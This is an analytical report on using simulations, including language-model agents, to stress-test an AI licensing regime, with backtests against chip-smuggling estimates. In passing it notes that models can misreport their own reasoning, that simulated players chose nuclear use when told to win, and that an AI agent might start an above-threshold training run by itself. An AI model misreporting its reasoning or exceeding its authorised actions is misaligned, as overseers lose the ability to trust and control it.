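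The most important thing for a licensing simulation to predict is what developers will do, and models predict this poorly. Le and colleagues gave models 15 possible responses, including complying, lobbying and suing, and asked which ones an actor took. Always answering "comply" scored 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two models scored 0.15 and 0.13 without help, and 0.18 and 0.25 after seeing the actor's past behavior. Models can often predict that a rule will hurt a developer, but they are little better than a fixed guess at predicting how the developer will respond.

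Their main case study covers the controls on advanced chips that the United States imposed in October 2022. Thirteen agents represented governments, chipmakers, AI labs and others. Over ten rounds of argument, the agents changed position once in 370 opportunities under one model and 13 times in 390 under another. American political actors wanted to expand the controls, and American and Chinese companies wanted them loosened. The agents for China's government and Taiwan preferred to keep the controls because each benefited from them.

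When the agents could make deals, they formed 77 coalitions, and none joined an American actor with a Chinese one. Le and colleagues then told every agent to include a rival, and 37 of 72 coalitions had both American and Chinese actors. One of the resulting ideas was a class of less powerful chips that both sides could verify and trade freely. The experiment can't show whether the two countries would accept a joint licensing regime, since the result changed with the instruction, but it does suggest terms that negotiators might discuss.

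One exchange in the case study shows how hard it is to keep later knowledge out of a simulation. Acting alone, the agent for the US executive proposed extending the controls to Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, but after hearing from the chipmakers it settled for adjusting the thresholds. Its first proposal was closer to history, since the real government extended the controls to those chips in October 2023. But Nvidia designed both chips in response to the 2022 rule, and the agent was supposed to know only what was public when that rule appeared. The proposal probably came from the model's training data, which ran to about 2024.

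Le and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using an old version of GPT-3.5, trained on text up to September 2021, for their main scores. Even that model correctly answered four of six questions about outcomes from 2023 or later, either by guessing well or because it had seen some newer text. Current models would probably reason better, but it would be harder to tell whether they were predicting outcomes or remembering them. The benchmark also includes 68 dated predictions about pending proposals, which the team can use as a cleaner test after the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

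The agents can also invent a deal between companies that only contributed to the same program. In a simulation of a federal program to give researchers computing power, agents for Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other. In reality, the two companies were among six firms that made separate commitments to the government.

### How instructions decide the outcome

The *War on the Rocks* article describes a small experiment that shows how much a simulation can depend on its prompts. Language models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. At first the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. The organizers then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally the organizers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players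 used nuclear weapons.

Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations, and Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blamed the models' training text, which is full of writing about coercion and deterrence. The new experiment suggests that the players' objectives matter at least as much, but each version was run only a few times. Unlike Payne's players, those in the new experiment had no assigned goals at first and could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. The organizers acknowledge that they don't know which difference mattered.

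Wolfe's escalation penalty had the opposite effect and produced a cautious Russia. A simulated developer told to win the race will presumably evade more than one told to run a profitable company, and neither result would measure evasion by real companies. The objective is an assumption, like the gain from evading, so a modeler has to vary it and report it.

Repeating the same run doesn't remove a bias. *War on the Rocks* compares it to weighing a steak repeatedly while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Suppose three language models play the example's developer 1,000 times each and evade in 10%, 35% and 70% of runs. Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points for that model, but the highest and lowest are 60 points apart. More runs would reduce the margin of error without closing the gap between models.

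### Using language-model players on the example regime

A modeler could begin with a control whose answer is already known. The table gives the deterrence formula's predictions for the example regime.

| Gain from evading | Chance of detection in six months | Break-even probability | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.167 | 0.16 | Comply, barely |
| $500 million | 0.536 | 0.16 | Comply |
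| $2 billion | 0.167 | 0.475 | Evade |
| $2 billion | 0.536 | 0.475 | Comply |

Language-model players needn't match the formula, since real executives wouldn't either. But if the models evade as often in the last row as in the third, they aren't responding to the registry, and the simulation can't show what the registry would achieve. Other controls could remove the licensing law or change only the company's name. If a new name changes the evasion rate, other details that ought to be irrelevant will change it too.

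These four cases, three objectives and three models from different companies make 36 combinations, so running each one 30 times would take 1,080 runs. Repeats are necessary because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Le and colleagues reran identical requests at the setting meant to remove randomness, a fifth of the predictions on their smallest test changed.

Each player should start from dated evidence of what its real-world counterpart has done, because in GPS-Bench documented behavior helped more reliably than description. For a licensing regime, some of that evidence comes from China. Under the country's interim rules on generative AI, the benchmark records thirteen firms filing registrations or launching only after a security clearance. Evidence on American developers includes Anthropic's shutdown in June and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6.

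A language model playing the authority can't be trusted to ignore the developer's true figures if they appear in its prompt, so keeping them out takes extra care. Wolfe recommends making players record the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. These records are a good source of new moves but weaker evidence of why players chose as they did, because models can misreport their own reasoning.

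Language models could also help choose which regimes to examine. Three settings for each of the eight parameters would give 6,561 possible regimes. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for good policy packages among about two billion combinations of 31 actions against political manipulation by AI. A language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if a given package were in force, and a model tuned to match public ratings scored the improvement. A search program then kept and recombined the best packages, taking cost and public support into account as well.

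Barnett and colleagues make clear that the scores measure how much harm people think a package would prevent, and they say such simulations should never replace decision-makers. A licensing regime could score well and still fail to detect a hidden training run. The method suits narrowing a long list of packages, after which the modeler can run the remaining ones through the detection and deterrence calculations.

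People and language models are best used in turn. Former regulators, company lawyers and engineers first play the actors in a few sessions. Language models can then try moves such as suspending the law or releasing a model openly, across hundreds of variations of the scenario. Finally, experts read a sample of the results and remove any moves that no real institution would make.

In the example, if a developer with $2 billion to gain evades at one of the invented rates of 10%, 35% or 70%, and inspectors find 16.7% of projects, the chance of an undetected attempt is about 8%, 29% or 58%. The modeler should carry all three results forward rather than use the average evasion rate of 38%, because no evidence favors the middle model.

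## Running the rules through many futures to find where they fail

The example regime depends on several numbers that nobody knows. Algorithmic efficiency might grow 1.5-fold or sixfold a year, and a developer might gain $500 million or $2 billion by evading the rules. A single best guess for each would hide the conditions in which the regime fails, so a modeler has to run the rules under many futures, each a complete combination of assumptions. A breakpoint is the value of an assumption at which a regime stops meeting its goal.

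### Models as experiments

*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) defines exploratory modeling as using computational experiments to help people reason about systems with significant uncertainty. The more familiar kind of modeling collects what is known into one model and uses it to predict. Engineers can do that for a wing because they can check the model in a wind tunnel, but nobody can check a model of AI development by running the next three years several times.

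*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992), an earlier paper for the US Army, includes a fictional account of a failed combat simulation. The Joint Chiefs commission it to guide their weapons purchases, and the designers put in every detail that might matter. The program grows to several million lines, and the staff can run only a few cases. Then someone finds that a small change in the inputs causes a big swing in the outcome. The project eventually collapses, and work begins on its successor.

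Bankes recommends building several small models, each for one question, and adding detail only where a simpler model indicates that it would change the answer. Sensitivity analysis, the study of how results change with the inputs, then becomes the main result instead of a final check. The example regime suits this approach because its formulas fit on a page. Ten uncertain inputs with three values each give 59,049 futures, so comparing four regimes takes 236,196 runs. A computer can do that easily with formulas, but not with a simulation in which language models play every developer.

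Bankes also warns that a small change in an input can make a result jump. In the example, without a registry, a developer with $520 million to gain complies and one with $525 million evades. A modeler who tested only a few widely spaced values could easily miss how close a regime was to that jump.

### Searching for the futures that break a rule

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed exploratory modeling into a procedure called robust decision making. They designed it for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how likely different conditions are, or how to value the outcomes. AI licensing involves all three kinds of disagreement.

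The modeler first lists the actions that policymakers control, the uncertainties they don't, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. In the example, the actions are changes to the threshold and the registry, the main uncertainties are efficiency and the gain from evading, the measure is the three-year goal, and the relationships are the formulas for threshold erosion, deterrence and detection.

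The modeler looks for a regime that does reasonably well in most futures, then has a computer search for futures in which that regime does badly. If the search finds any, the modeler revises the regime and searches again. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the purpose of this method as making better decisions, not better predictions.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on sustainable development over the twenty-first century. They adapted a simple model of population, the economy and the environment, with 43 uncertain inputs, and scored the results on four measures that gave different weight to poor countries and to the environment. A fixed increase in the rate at which economies reduce pollution looked promising at first, but the search found many futures in which it did badly on measures that counted poor countries or the environment. No other fixed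 increase did acceptably everywhere.

The team then tried policies that set a milestone and adjusted their efforts to meet it. These did better, but the computer still found futures in which they failed. A further adjustment, Safety Valve, worked in nearly all futures. The team used probabilities only after this, to ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

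Running the rules through many futures requires a modeler to include some that a forecaster would discard. Lempert and colleagues treat a future as plausible unless available information refutes it, and would rather include an impossible future than omit one that turns out to matter. The modeler can remove an impossible future later if the conclusion depends on it.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends the same approach for AI companies' safety policies. Mengesha argues that planning from a forecast tends to fail either because the parties never agree on the forecast or because they agree and events turn out differently. Congress could easily fail in the first way, given the dispute over whether runaway AI progress will begin in 2027 or much later.

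### Scoring by goal and by regret

A modeler can score a regime by whether it meets a goal in each future and count the successes. This is the natural method for the example, because the regime's goal there is to prevent a particular event. But the count doesn't distinguish a narrow failure from a disastrous one, or a cheap success from an expensive one.

Regret measures how much worse a regime does than the best available alternative in the same future. Lempert and colleagues define it as

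regret of regime j in future f = best performance of any regime in f − performance of j in f.

If the cheapest adequate regime in some future would have cost $2 billion and legislators chose one that cost $3 billion, their regret is $1 billion. If every regime would have failed, their regret may be close to zero, because no other choice would have helped. A modeler who reported only regret could therefore recommend a regime that usually fails.

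The largest regret across all futures is a common way to compare options, but Lempert and colleagues note that it can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, and that participants can manipulate it by misstating the weight they give to different futures. McPhail, Maier and colleagues explain in *Robustness Metrics* why measures of robustness can rank the same options differently. The measures differ in whether they compare an option with its rivals or with a fixed standard, and in whether they count every future or only the worst. The team tested this explanation on water supply in Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como, and flood protection on an imaginary river modeled on the Rhine. A modeler who uses only one measure should be able to justify it before seeing the results.

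### Where university AI rules stop giving answers

In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) used a related method, without a numerical model, to find where written rules break down. Poudyal collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and tested each university's documents against 15 scenarios, for a total of 75 cases. The scenarios covered five areas, such as assessment and research, at three levels of AI autonomy. For example, a student might use AI for help with drafting, delegate an assignment to it, or have it complete a whole semester's work.

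For each case, Poudyal asked whether the rules recognized the situation, gave someone the authority and criteria to decide it, and set out a procedure that affected people could follow. Poudyal also checked whether the rules contradicted each other, included safeguards and provided a way to update the rules. High marks on one question could not make up for failure on another, since a fair principle is of little use if nobody has the authority to apply it.

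The rules gave a usable route to a decision in 16 of 25 cases at the lowest level of autonomy, four of 25 when people delegated tasks, and none of 25 when AI acted largely by itself. The point at which they failed also depended on the subject. Rules on assessment mostly worked under delegation, but rules on identity and representation failed even when a student used AI privately to follow a lecture. In 50 of the 75 cases, the documents named someone responsible but did not give that person enough criteria or procedure. The documents did not contradict one another in any case.

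Poudyal did the coding alone. The study used only public documents, so a university with good internal procedures could look unprepared. The strict scoring also makes failure more likely. Poudyal doesn't claim that the most autonomous scenarios will happen. The result is strong evidence about gaps in the published rules, but weak evidence about how the universities would handle a real case.

A modeler could apply the same test to a licensing statute before calculating anything. The example rules are clear about a company that trains one model in one run, but less clear about a company that combines two models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, because they count later training of "the same model" without defining that phrase. If an AI agent with a broad research assignment started a run above the threshold by itself, the rules would not specify who should have applied for the license.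 Inspections would not resolve these cases, and a program that treated them as covered without flagging them would make the regime look better than it is as written.

### Six futures for the example regime

The worked example combines three rates of efficiency gain (g) with two levels of tension to make six futures. Tension here represents only one effect of rivalry between states, which is that a government that wants a lead may reward the company that provides it. The developer's gain from evading is $500 million at low tension and $2 billion at high tension. The other assumptions stay the same, including a $100 million cost of evading, a $2 billion penalty and a six-month unlicensed project.

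A regime has to pass two tests in each future. For three years, its threshold must keep anyone from legally training the dangerous model without a license. The detection probability must also exceed the break-even level, so that breaking the law is unprofitable. The second test matters in all six futures because, even at the slowest efficiency gain, the largest developers could afford the dangerous run after about 1.2 years.

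The table compares four versions of the regime. In the falling version, the threshold drops smoothly by two-thirds each year. The word in brackets gives the reason for each failure.

| Efficiency gain (g) | Tension | Fixed threshold | Falling threshold | Fixed threshold and registry | Falling threshold and registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Low | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 3 | Low | Fails (threshold) | Holds | Fails (threshold) | Holds |
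| 6 | Low | Fails (threshold) | Holds | Fails (threshold) | Holds |
| 1.5 | High | Fails (evasion) | Fails (evasion) | Holds | Holds |
| 3 | High | Fails (both) | Fails (evasion) | Fails (threshold) | Holds |
| 6 | High | Fails (both) | Fails (evasion) | Fails (threshold) | Holds |
| Futures in which it holds | | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The fixed threshold lasts until the three-year deadline only at g = 1.5, whereas the falling threshold lasts at all three rates. The falling threshold keeps developers from legally avoiding the licence as algorithms improve, but it doesn't address illegal projects. Without a registry, inspectors find 16.7% of six-month projects, which is just enough to deter a developer at low tension but far short of the 47.5% needed at high tension. The registry raises detection to 53.6%, which is enough even at high tension, but it doesn't stop better algorithms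 from undermining a fixed threshold.

The two additions therefore complement each other. At high tension with g at 3 or 6, the regime still fails if only one is added. A modeler who tested them separately in those futures would conclude that neither was worth having.

The falling threshold works whenever tension is low, and the registry works whenever efficiency grows slowly. If legislators could add only one, the falling threshold would be the better choice in this example as long as low tension is more likely than slow efficiency growth. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency makes slow growth look unlikely, which favors the falling threshold unless high tension is nearly certain.

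To score the regimes by regret, suppose a failure costs $100 billion, the registry costs $1 billion, and the falling threshold costs $2 billion in delays to harmless projects. These figures are invented.

| Regime | Futures in which it holds | Largest regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 1 | $99 billion | $81.5 billion |
| Falling threshold | 3 | $101 billion | $50.2 billion |
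| Fixed threshold and registry | 2 | $99 billion | $65.8 billion |
| Falling threshold and registry | 6 | $3 billion | $1.2 billion |

The regime with both additions does best on every measure. Its largest regret comes in the easiest future, where the plain fixed threshold would have been enough, and is smaller than the plain threshold's largest regret unless a failure would cost less than about $4 billion. The falling threshold alone holds in more futures than the fixed threshold with a registry, but its largest regret is slightly higher, because in one future legislators pay for the falling threshold when they needed the registry.

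Testing only six futures can also make a regime look safer than it is. Suppose a modeler drew thousands of futures evenly from a wider range, with g between 1.5 and 10 and the gain from evading between $250 million and $4 billion. The regime with both additions would hold in only about 35% of them. The fixed threshold with a registry would hold in 4.7%, the falling threshold alone in 4.2%, and the plain fixed threshold in 0.6%. Both 35% and six out of six depend on which futures the modeler included, so neither is the probability that the regime will work. The breakpoints are more useful because they don't depend on that choice.

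### Breaking the regime that held everywhere

The regime with both additions survived all six futures, so the next step is to look for conditions in which it fails. Each breakpoint in the table holds only if everything else stays the same.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Breakpoint | Futures that fail beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from evading | Up to $2 billion | About $2.5 billion | Those with a gain above the breakpoint |
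| Yearly efficiency gain | Up to 6 | About 6.5 | Those with a rate above the breakpoint |
| Compute needed for the dangerous capability today | 10^27 | 8 × 10^26 | Both with g = 6 |
| Penalty | $2 billion | About $1.55 billion | All three with high tension |
| Monthly chance of detection | 12% | About 10.2% | All three with high tension |
| Length of an unlicensed project | 6 months | About 5 months | All three with high tension |
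| Share of projects that inspectors can never find, if the rest keep a 12% monthly chance of detection | 0% | About 11% | All three with high tension |

Some of these margins are thin. The breakpoint for efficiency is only slightly above Ho and colleagues' estimate. Nobody knows to within 20% how much compute the dangerous capability takes, so the regime has close to even odds of succeeding at g = 6. Legal restructuring that saved a developer a fifth of its training compute would have the same effect as a lower requirement.

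The breakpoints also overstate the regime's safety, because several assumptions can be slightly wrong at once. Suppose the gain from evading were $2.2 billion, the monthly chance of detection 11% and the penalty $1.9 billion. None of these changes alone would make the developer evade, but together they would, because the detection probability would be 0.503, below the break-even of 0.512.

The deterrence results depend most on the length of the project. Without a registry, the probability of detection at low tension is 0.167, just above the break-even of 0.16. If the project takes five months instead of six, the probability falls to 0.141 and the regime no longer deters. Deterrence would also fail if the gain rose from $500 million to about $521 million. With the registry, a five-month project at high tension has a 0.472 chance of detection, just below the break-even of 0.475. The table shows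 how many futures each regime would survive if the project were one month shorter and nothing else changed.

| Regime | Six-month project | Five-month project |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Falling threshold | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Fixed threshold and registry | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Falling threshold and registry | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

In the six-month column, the falling threshold alone succeeds three times, but all three are the same success, deterrence at low tension, counted at three rates of efficiency. That success depends on a difference of less than one percentage point. A legislator shown only this column would think the falling threshold alone was a reasonable compromise, so a modeler should report how narrowly a regime passes as well as how often.

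The formulas are also uncertain. If a developer keeps what it learned after being caught, its break-even detection probability rises to 0.20 at low tension and 0.95 at high tension. The four regimes would then survive zero, zero, one and three futures, the same counts as with a five-month project. No affordable registry would reach 95% detection, so at high tension the authority would need a much larger penalty or a way to keep the developer from benefiting from the illegal model.

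Raising the penalty to $3 billion lowers the high-tension break-even to 0.38, and the regime then holds for projects as short as 3.7 months. But bankruptcy caps a company's loss, so a firm worth less than about $250 million would still gain from evading, even at low tension and with the registry. At g = 6, the dangerous run would take about 1,300 H100-equivalents for 100 days by the end of the third year, which a small firm could plausibly rent. So the simulation should include such firms in the fast futures, even if none of them could afford the run today.

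All six futures also assume that the regime covers every developer able to build the dangerous model. If only one country adopts the regime and a rival country's developers are six months behind, they can train the model in 1.2 to 1.7 years, depending on the efficiency gain. The regime then fails in all six futures, regardless of the threshold or the registry. Modelers should make who adopts the rules one of the first assumptions they vary, since it can overturn every other result.

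### Revising the threshold

The threshold in the example falls continuously, but an agency would more likely revise it once a year. Suppose it stays at 10^26 for the first year, then drops to 3.3 × 10^25 in the second and 1.1 × 10^25 in the third. At g = 6, the compute needed for the dangerous capability falls to the second-year threshold after 1.9 years, about five weeks before the next cut. The breakpoint for efficiency drops from 6.5 to about 4.5, and the regime with both additions holds in only four of the six futures.

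Legislators could fix this by making each cut at the start of the year instead of the end, so that the threshold begins at 3.3 × 10^25. The breakpoint then returns to 6.5. The problem would not have appeared in a model with continuous change, because it comes from when in the year the cuts happen, not from their size.

A better repair would follow Lempert and colleagues' advice to adapt as information arrives. Each year, the authority could measure how much algorithmic efficiency had improved and lower the threshold by the same factor. This would restore the tenfold margin every year, so the threshold would hold unless efficiency grew more than tenfold within a single year. The authority would not need to forecast g. If progress were slow, the threshold would fall more slowly than under the fixed schedule, and fewer harmless projects would need a license. After three years at g = 1.5, the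 threshold would be about 3 × 10^25 instead of 3.7 × 10^24.

This rule depends on measuring efficiency gains accurately. If the true gain were sixfold and the authority measured 4.5-fold every year, the threshold would fail about two weeks before the three-year deadline. The simulated authority must also use only what it would know at the time. Paz calls this "temporal observation discipline" and applies it to studies of students, where researchers can accidentally use later results to explain earlier choices. A simulated authority would make the same mistake if it used this year's efficiency gain to set this year's threshold.

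Breakpoints can also trigger other changes. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would record in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios and what resources they would commit. Some would post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. A licensing authority could record that it would hire more inspectors if investigators found a hidden project that had taken less than five months, or seek a larger penalty if a government offered a developer more than $2.5 billion. However, Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, and Lempert and colleagues observe that decision-makers sometimes use a promise to adapt as an excuse for delay.

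### The cost in licenses

A falling threshold protects the goal by requiring licenses for many more projects, most of them harmless. After three years, the threshold in the example is 1/27 of its starting value. Nobody has measured how many training runs that would add, so this example assumes that each tenfold cut triples the number. If 68 developers a year apply at first, as in Epoch AI's median projection for 10^26, about 330 a year would apply by the end of the third year. At 60 days per review, the number of open reviews would rise from 11 to 54.

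A heavy workload can make the regime fail, as well as make it expensive. An authority that can finish 100 reviews a year would keep up for about nine months. After 2.3 years, its backlog would add more than ten months to each applicant's wait. If avoiding each extra month is worth $50 million to a developer, the gain from evading at high tension would rise from $2 billion to more than $2.5 billion, past the breakpoint. The regime would then fail in all three high-tension futures because the authority was too slow, even though the threshold and the inspectors were working as planned. Finishing about 145 reviews a year would keep the gain below the breakpoint until the deadline.

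The additional licenses still look worthwhile in the example. Without the falling threshold, the regime fails whenever efficiency grows threefold a year or faster, with or without a registry. The case would be weaker if the dangerous capability took much more than 10^27 operations, because a higher fixed margin could then give the same protection with fewer applications, or if reviews stopped useful research instead of delaying it. A statute that schedules lower thresholds should also schedule the extra reviewers, because hiring them after a queue forms would be too late for developers already deciding whether to wait.

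## Checking the model against what has happened

The regime with a falling threshold and a registry held in all six futures, but the same few formulas produced all six. Running thousands more would not expose a bug in the program or a wrong assumption about how evaders behave. To find those errors, a modeler has to check that the code does what its author intended, that the assumptions match the evidence, and that the output matches events. All three checks are needed because a correctly coded model can rest on a bad assumption, and a model with two errors that cancel out can match events for a while.

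### Checking the code

Running the model on cases with a known answer catches many programming errors. In the example, nobody should evade if inspectors find every project, and a fixed threshold should last forever if algorithms stop improving. Even a small error can reverse a result. If the program treated the 3% monthly chance of detection as a yearly one, it would put the chance of finding a six-month project at 1.5% instead of 16.7%, and the falling threshold alone would then fail in every future. A second programmer who rebuilt the model from its written description would probably catch this error, because the two versions would give different results.

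Published calculations need the same check. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Grunewald and Aird (2023) recommend a registry of exported AI chips with random inspections. They calculate that inspectors would have to sample 500 chips out of a million to be 90% confident that smugglers had not diverted 10,000. If 10,000 chips, or one in 100, are missing, the chance that a sample of n chips includes a missing one is 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 90% for 229 chips and 99% for 458. A sample of 500 fits 99% confidence, or 90% if inspections miss half of the diverted chips. Readers can find this discrepancy because the report gives its inputs.

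### The nearest thing to a trial run

Most of the example's assumptions can't be tested directly, because no American developer has yet had to choose between applying for a statutory AI license and evading the law. The best available evidence comes from US export controls. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has required a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Like the example regime, the controls restrict compute above a numerical limit, and a small agency enforces them against people with much to gain from evasion. Researchers also published projections of evasion before most of it happened, which makes a backtest possible.

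Writing in October 2023, Grunewald and Aird thought smugglers were moving hundreds of controlled chips a year into China. They estimated how many could arrive in 2025 if people linked to the Chinese state made a concerted effort to smuggle them and the United States took no new countermeasures. In one scenario, smugglers set up shell companies in several countries, each buying about 100 chips a year from distributors. In the other, they run a few real cloud companies that buy in bulk and divert most of the chips. Two cloud companies that each bought 8,000 chips a year and diverted 80% would move 12,800, close to the 14,000 the full calculation gave.

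| Projection for 2025 | Median number of chips | 95% interval | Chance of more than 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 | 13% |
| Cloud companies | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 | 33% |
| Overall view | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 | About 20% |

The overall figure is lower than the one for cloud companies partly because Grunewald and Aird suspected that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks.

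### How much smuggling there seems to have been

By June 2025 the evidence pointed to much more smuggling. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023 the same two researchers had given even odds that a concerted effort would move more than 12,500 that year, so their median rose elevenfold. They based the new estimate on reports from six news outlets and 132 listings for controlled chips they found on Chinese online marketplaces.

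Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it compiled allegations from indictments and news investigations that about 282,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted. It reduced that total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, then divided by the share of smuggling that investigators probably detect. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then scaled the result up to include buyers who bypass those sellers. Both calculations used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain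 number at random many times to produce a range of estimates. The median was 530,000 for the calculation based on allegations and 700,000 for the one based on sellers.

The share that investigators detect is the biggest unknown in the calculation from allegations. The table shows how it affects the result if half of the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China. The last column converts each share into the chance of finding a six-month project, assuming investigators needed a year to detect that share and found cases at a steady rate.

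| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents | Chance of finding a six-month project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.41 million | 5% |
| 25% | 564,000 | 13% |
| 60% | 235,000 | 37% |
| 80% | 176,000 | 55% |

The central estimate of chip smuggling depends partly on how often other crimes are detected. Epoch AI used a median detection rate of about 25%, influenced by estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

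Epoch AI's method of combining its two calculations also makes the final range a little too narrow. It averaged random draws from both, so a high draw from one often offset a low draw from the other. Averaging doesn't help if one method is wrong. Picking one method at random for each draw would give a 90% interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

### How the 2023 projection did

Grunewald and Aird projected far too few chips. Epoch AI's median for 2025 alone is 280,000, about 50 times theirs and above the top of their 95% interval. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale that matches their interval and their 20% chance of more than 25,000 chips gives a chance of under 2% for 280,000 or more.

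The gap doesn't depend entirely on Epoch AI's modeling. Prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips, and according to the indictment, $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. At the average price in that case, this would be about 16,000 chips, or three times the median projection for the whole year. The courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

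The projection did better on routes. Its list of ten likely transit countries included Singapore and Malaysia, which both appear in later cases. It also projected a much larger volume for cloud companies buying in bulk than for shell companies. Two bulk cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed, account for about 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. The Megaspeed case resembles the cloud scenario at a larger scale, since about 50,000 chips are allegedly missing from its data centers. The Supermicro case mixes the two scenarios. The buyer lacked the capacity to use what it ordered, like a shell company, but it bought in bulk, allegedly with help from inside the manufacturer. Grunewald and Aird had mentioned the risk of insider help, but neither scenario relied on it.

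The later CNAS model was not obviously better on this point. It gave a 75% chance that small orders through resellers were the only major route in 2024. That may have been true that year, but it leaves out the route that most allegations since then involve.

The projection was low partly because the rules changed. Two weeks after Grunewald and Aird published, BIS extended the controls to Nvidia's A800 and H800, and in April 2025 it restricted the H20, another chip designed for the Chinese market. Each change made smuggled chips more valuable. In a licensing model, the gain from evasion should likewise rise when legislators tighten the rules by lowering the threshold.

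The later estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Grunewald worked on both the IAPS and CNAS reports, Epoch AI modeled its count of sellers on the CNAS one, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure into 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers a more independent check on China's total computing power. Its author estimated demand at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as Zakaria's estimate of supply, and the two did not compare numbers until they had finished. The author warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

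### What the backtest means for the example

The example assumes a 3% chance of detection each month, or 31% over a year. Epoch AI's median of 25% covers smuggling over two years, so the assumption looks optimistic. If investigators took a year to detect a quarter of cases, the chance of finding a six-month project would be 13%. If they took two years, it would be 7%. Both are below the 16% needed to deter even the developer with $500 million to gain. With the registry, the example assumes 12% a month, or 78% over a year, which is near the most optimistic end of Epoch AI's range.

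Even 13% may be too high an estimate of detection under a licensing regime, because a licensing authority has to find a training run before it finishes. Epoch AI counts smuggling as detected even if investigators learn of it afterward, and catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments too.

The deterrence formula can also be backtested. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a smuggler who risks only the shipment would break even with a 33 to 50% chance of losing it. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips were not substantially more expensive than legal ones in the United States, and with a markup of only 10% the break-even chance is 9%. Grunewald and Aird guessed that smugglers would lose about 2% of chips on the way, so the formula predicts smuggling at any of these prices. Smuggling did happen, but this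 is a weak test because the formula doesn't predict how many chips would be smuggled, and 1,000 would have fit it as well as 280,000.

None of this tests the projections of a decade-long covert project, because there is no comparable case on record. Past events are also a poor test of language-model players, which may have read about them in training.

### Renting instead of smuggling

Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips without smuggling them. The 2023 controls mainly regulated where hardware went, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, so a Malaysian company could import the chips and rent them to a Chinese one. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted such rentals,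 but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS instead treated training models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses.

The response to the April 2025 restrictions was large. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites Financial Times reporting that both companies had since steadily shifted training to places such as Singapore and Malaysia. ByteDance then arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* puts the likely cost of the hardware above $2.5 billion. Epoch AI's case list implies that a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so this one legal contract would supply about 90,000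 H100-equivalents, nearly a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the amount smuggled in 2025.

Epoch AI left rented computing out of its smuggling estimate, and public data on rented computing is patchy. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes one Malaysian campus with about 584,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as smugglers moved in two years. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) found Chinese cloud companies and data center operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in August.

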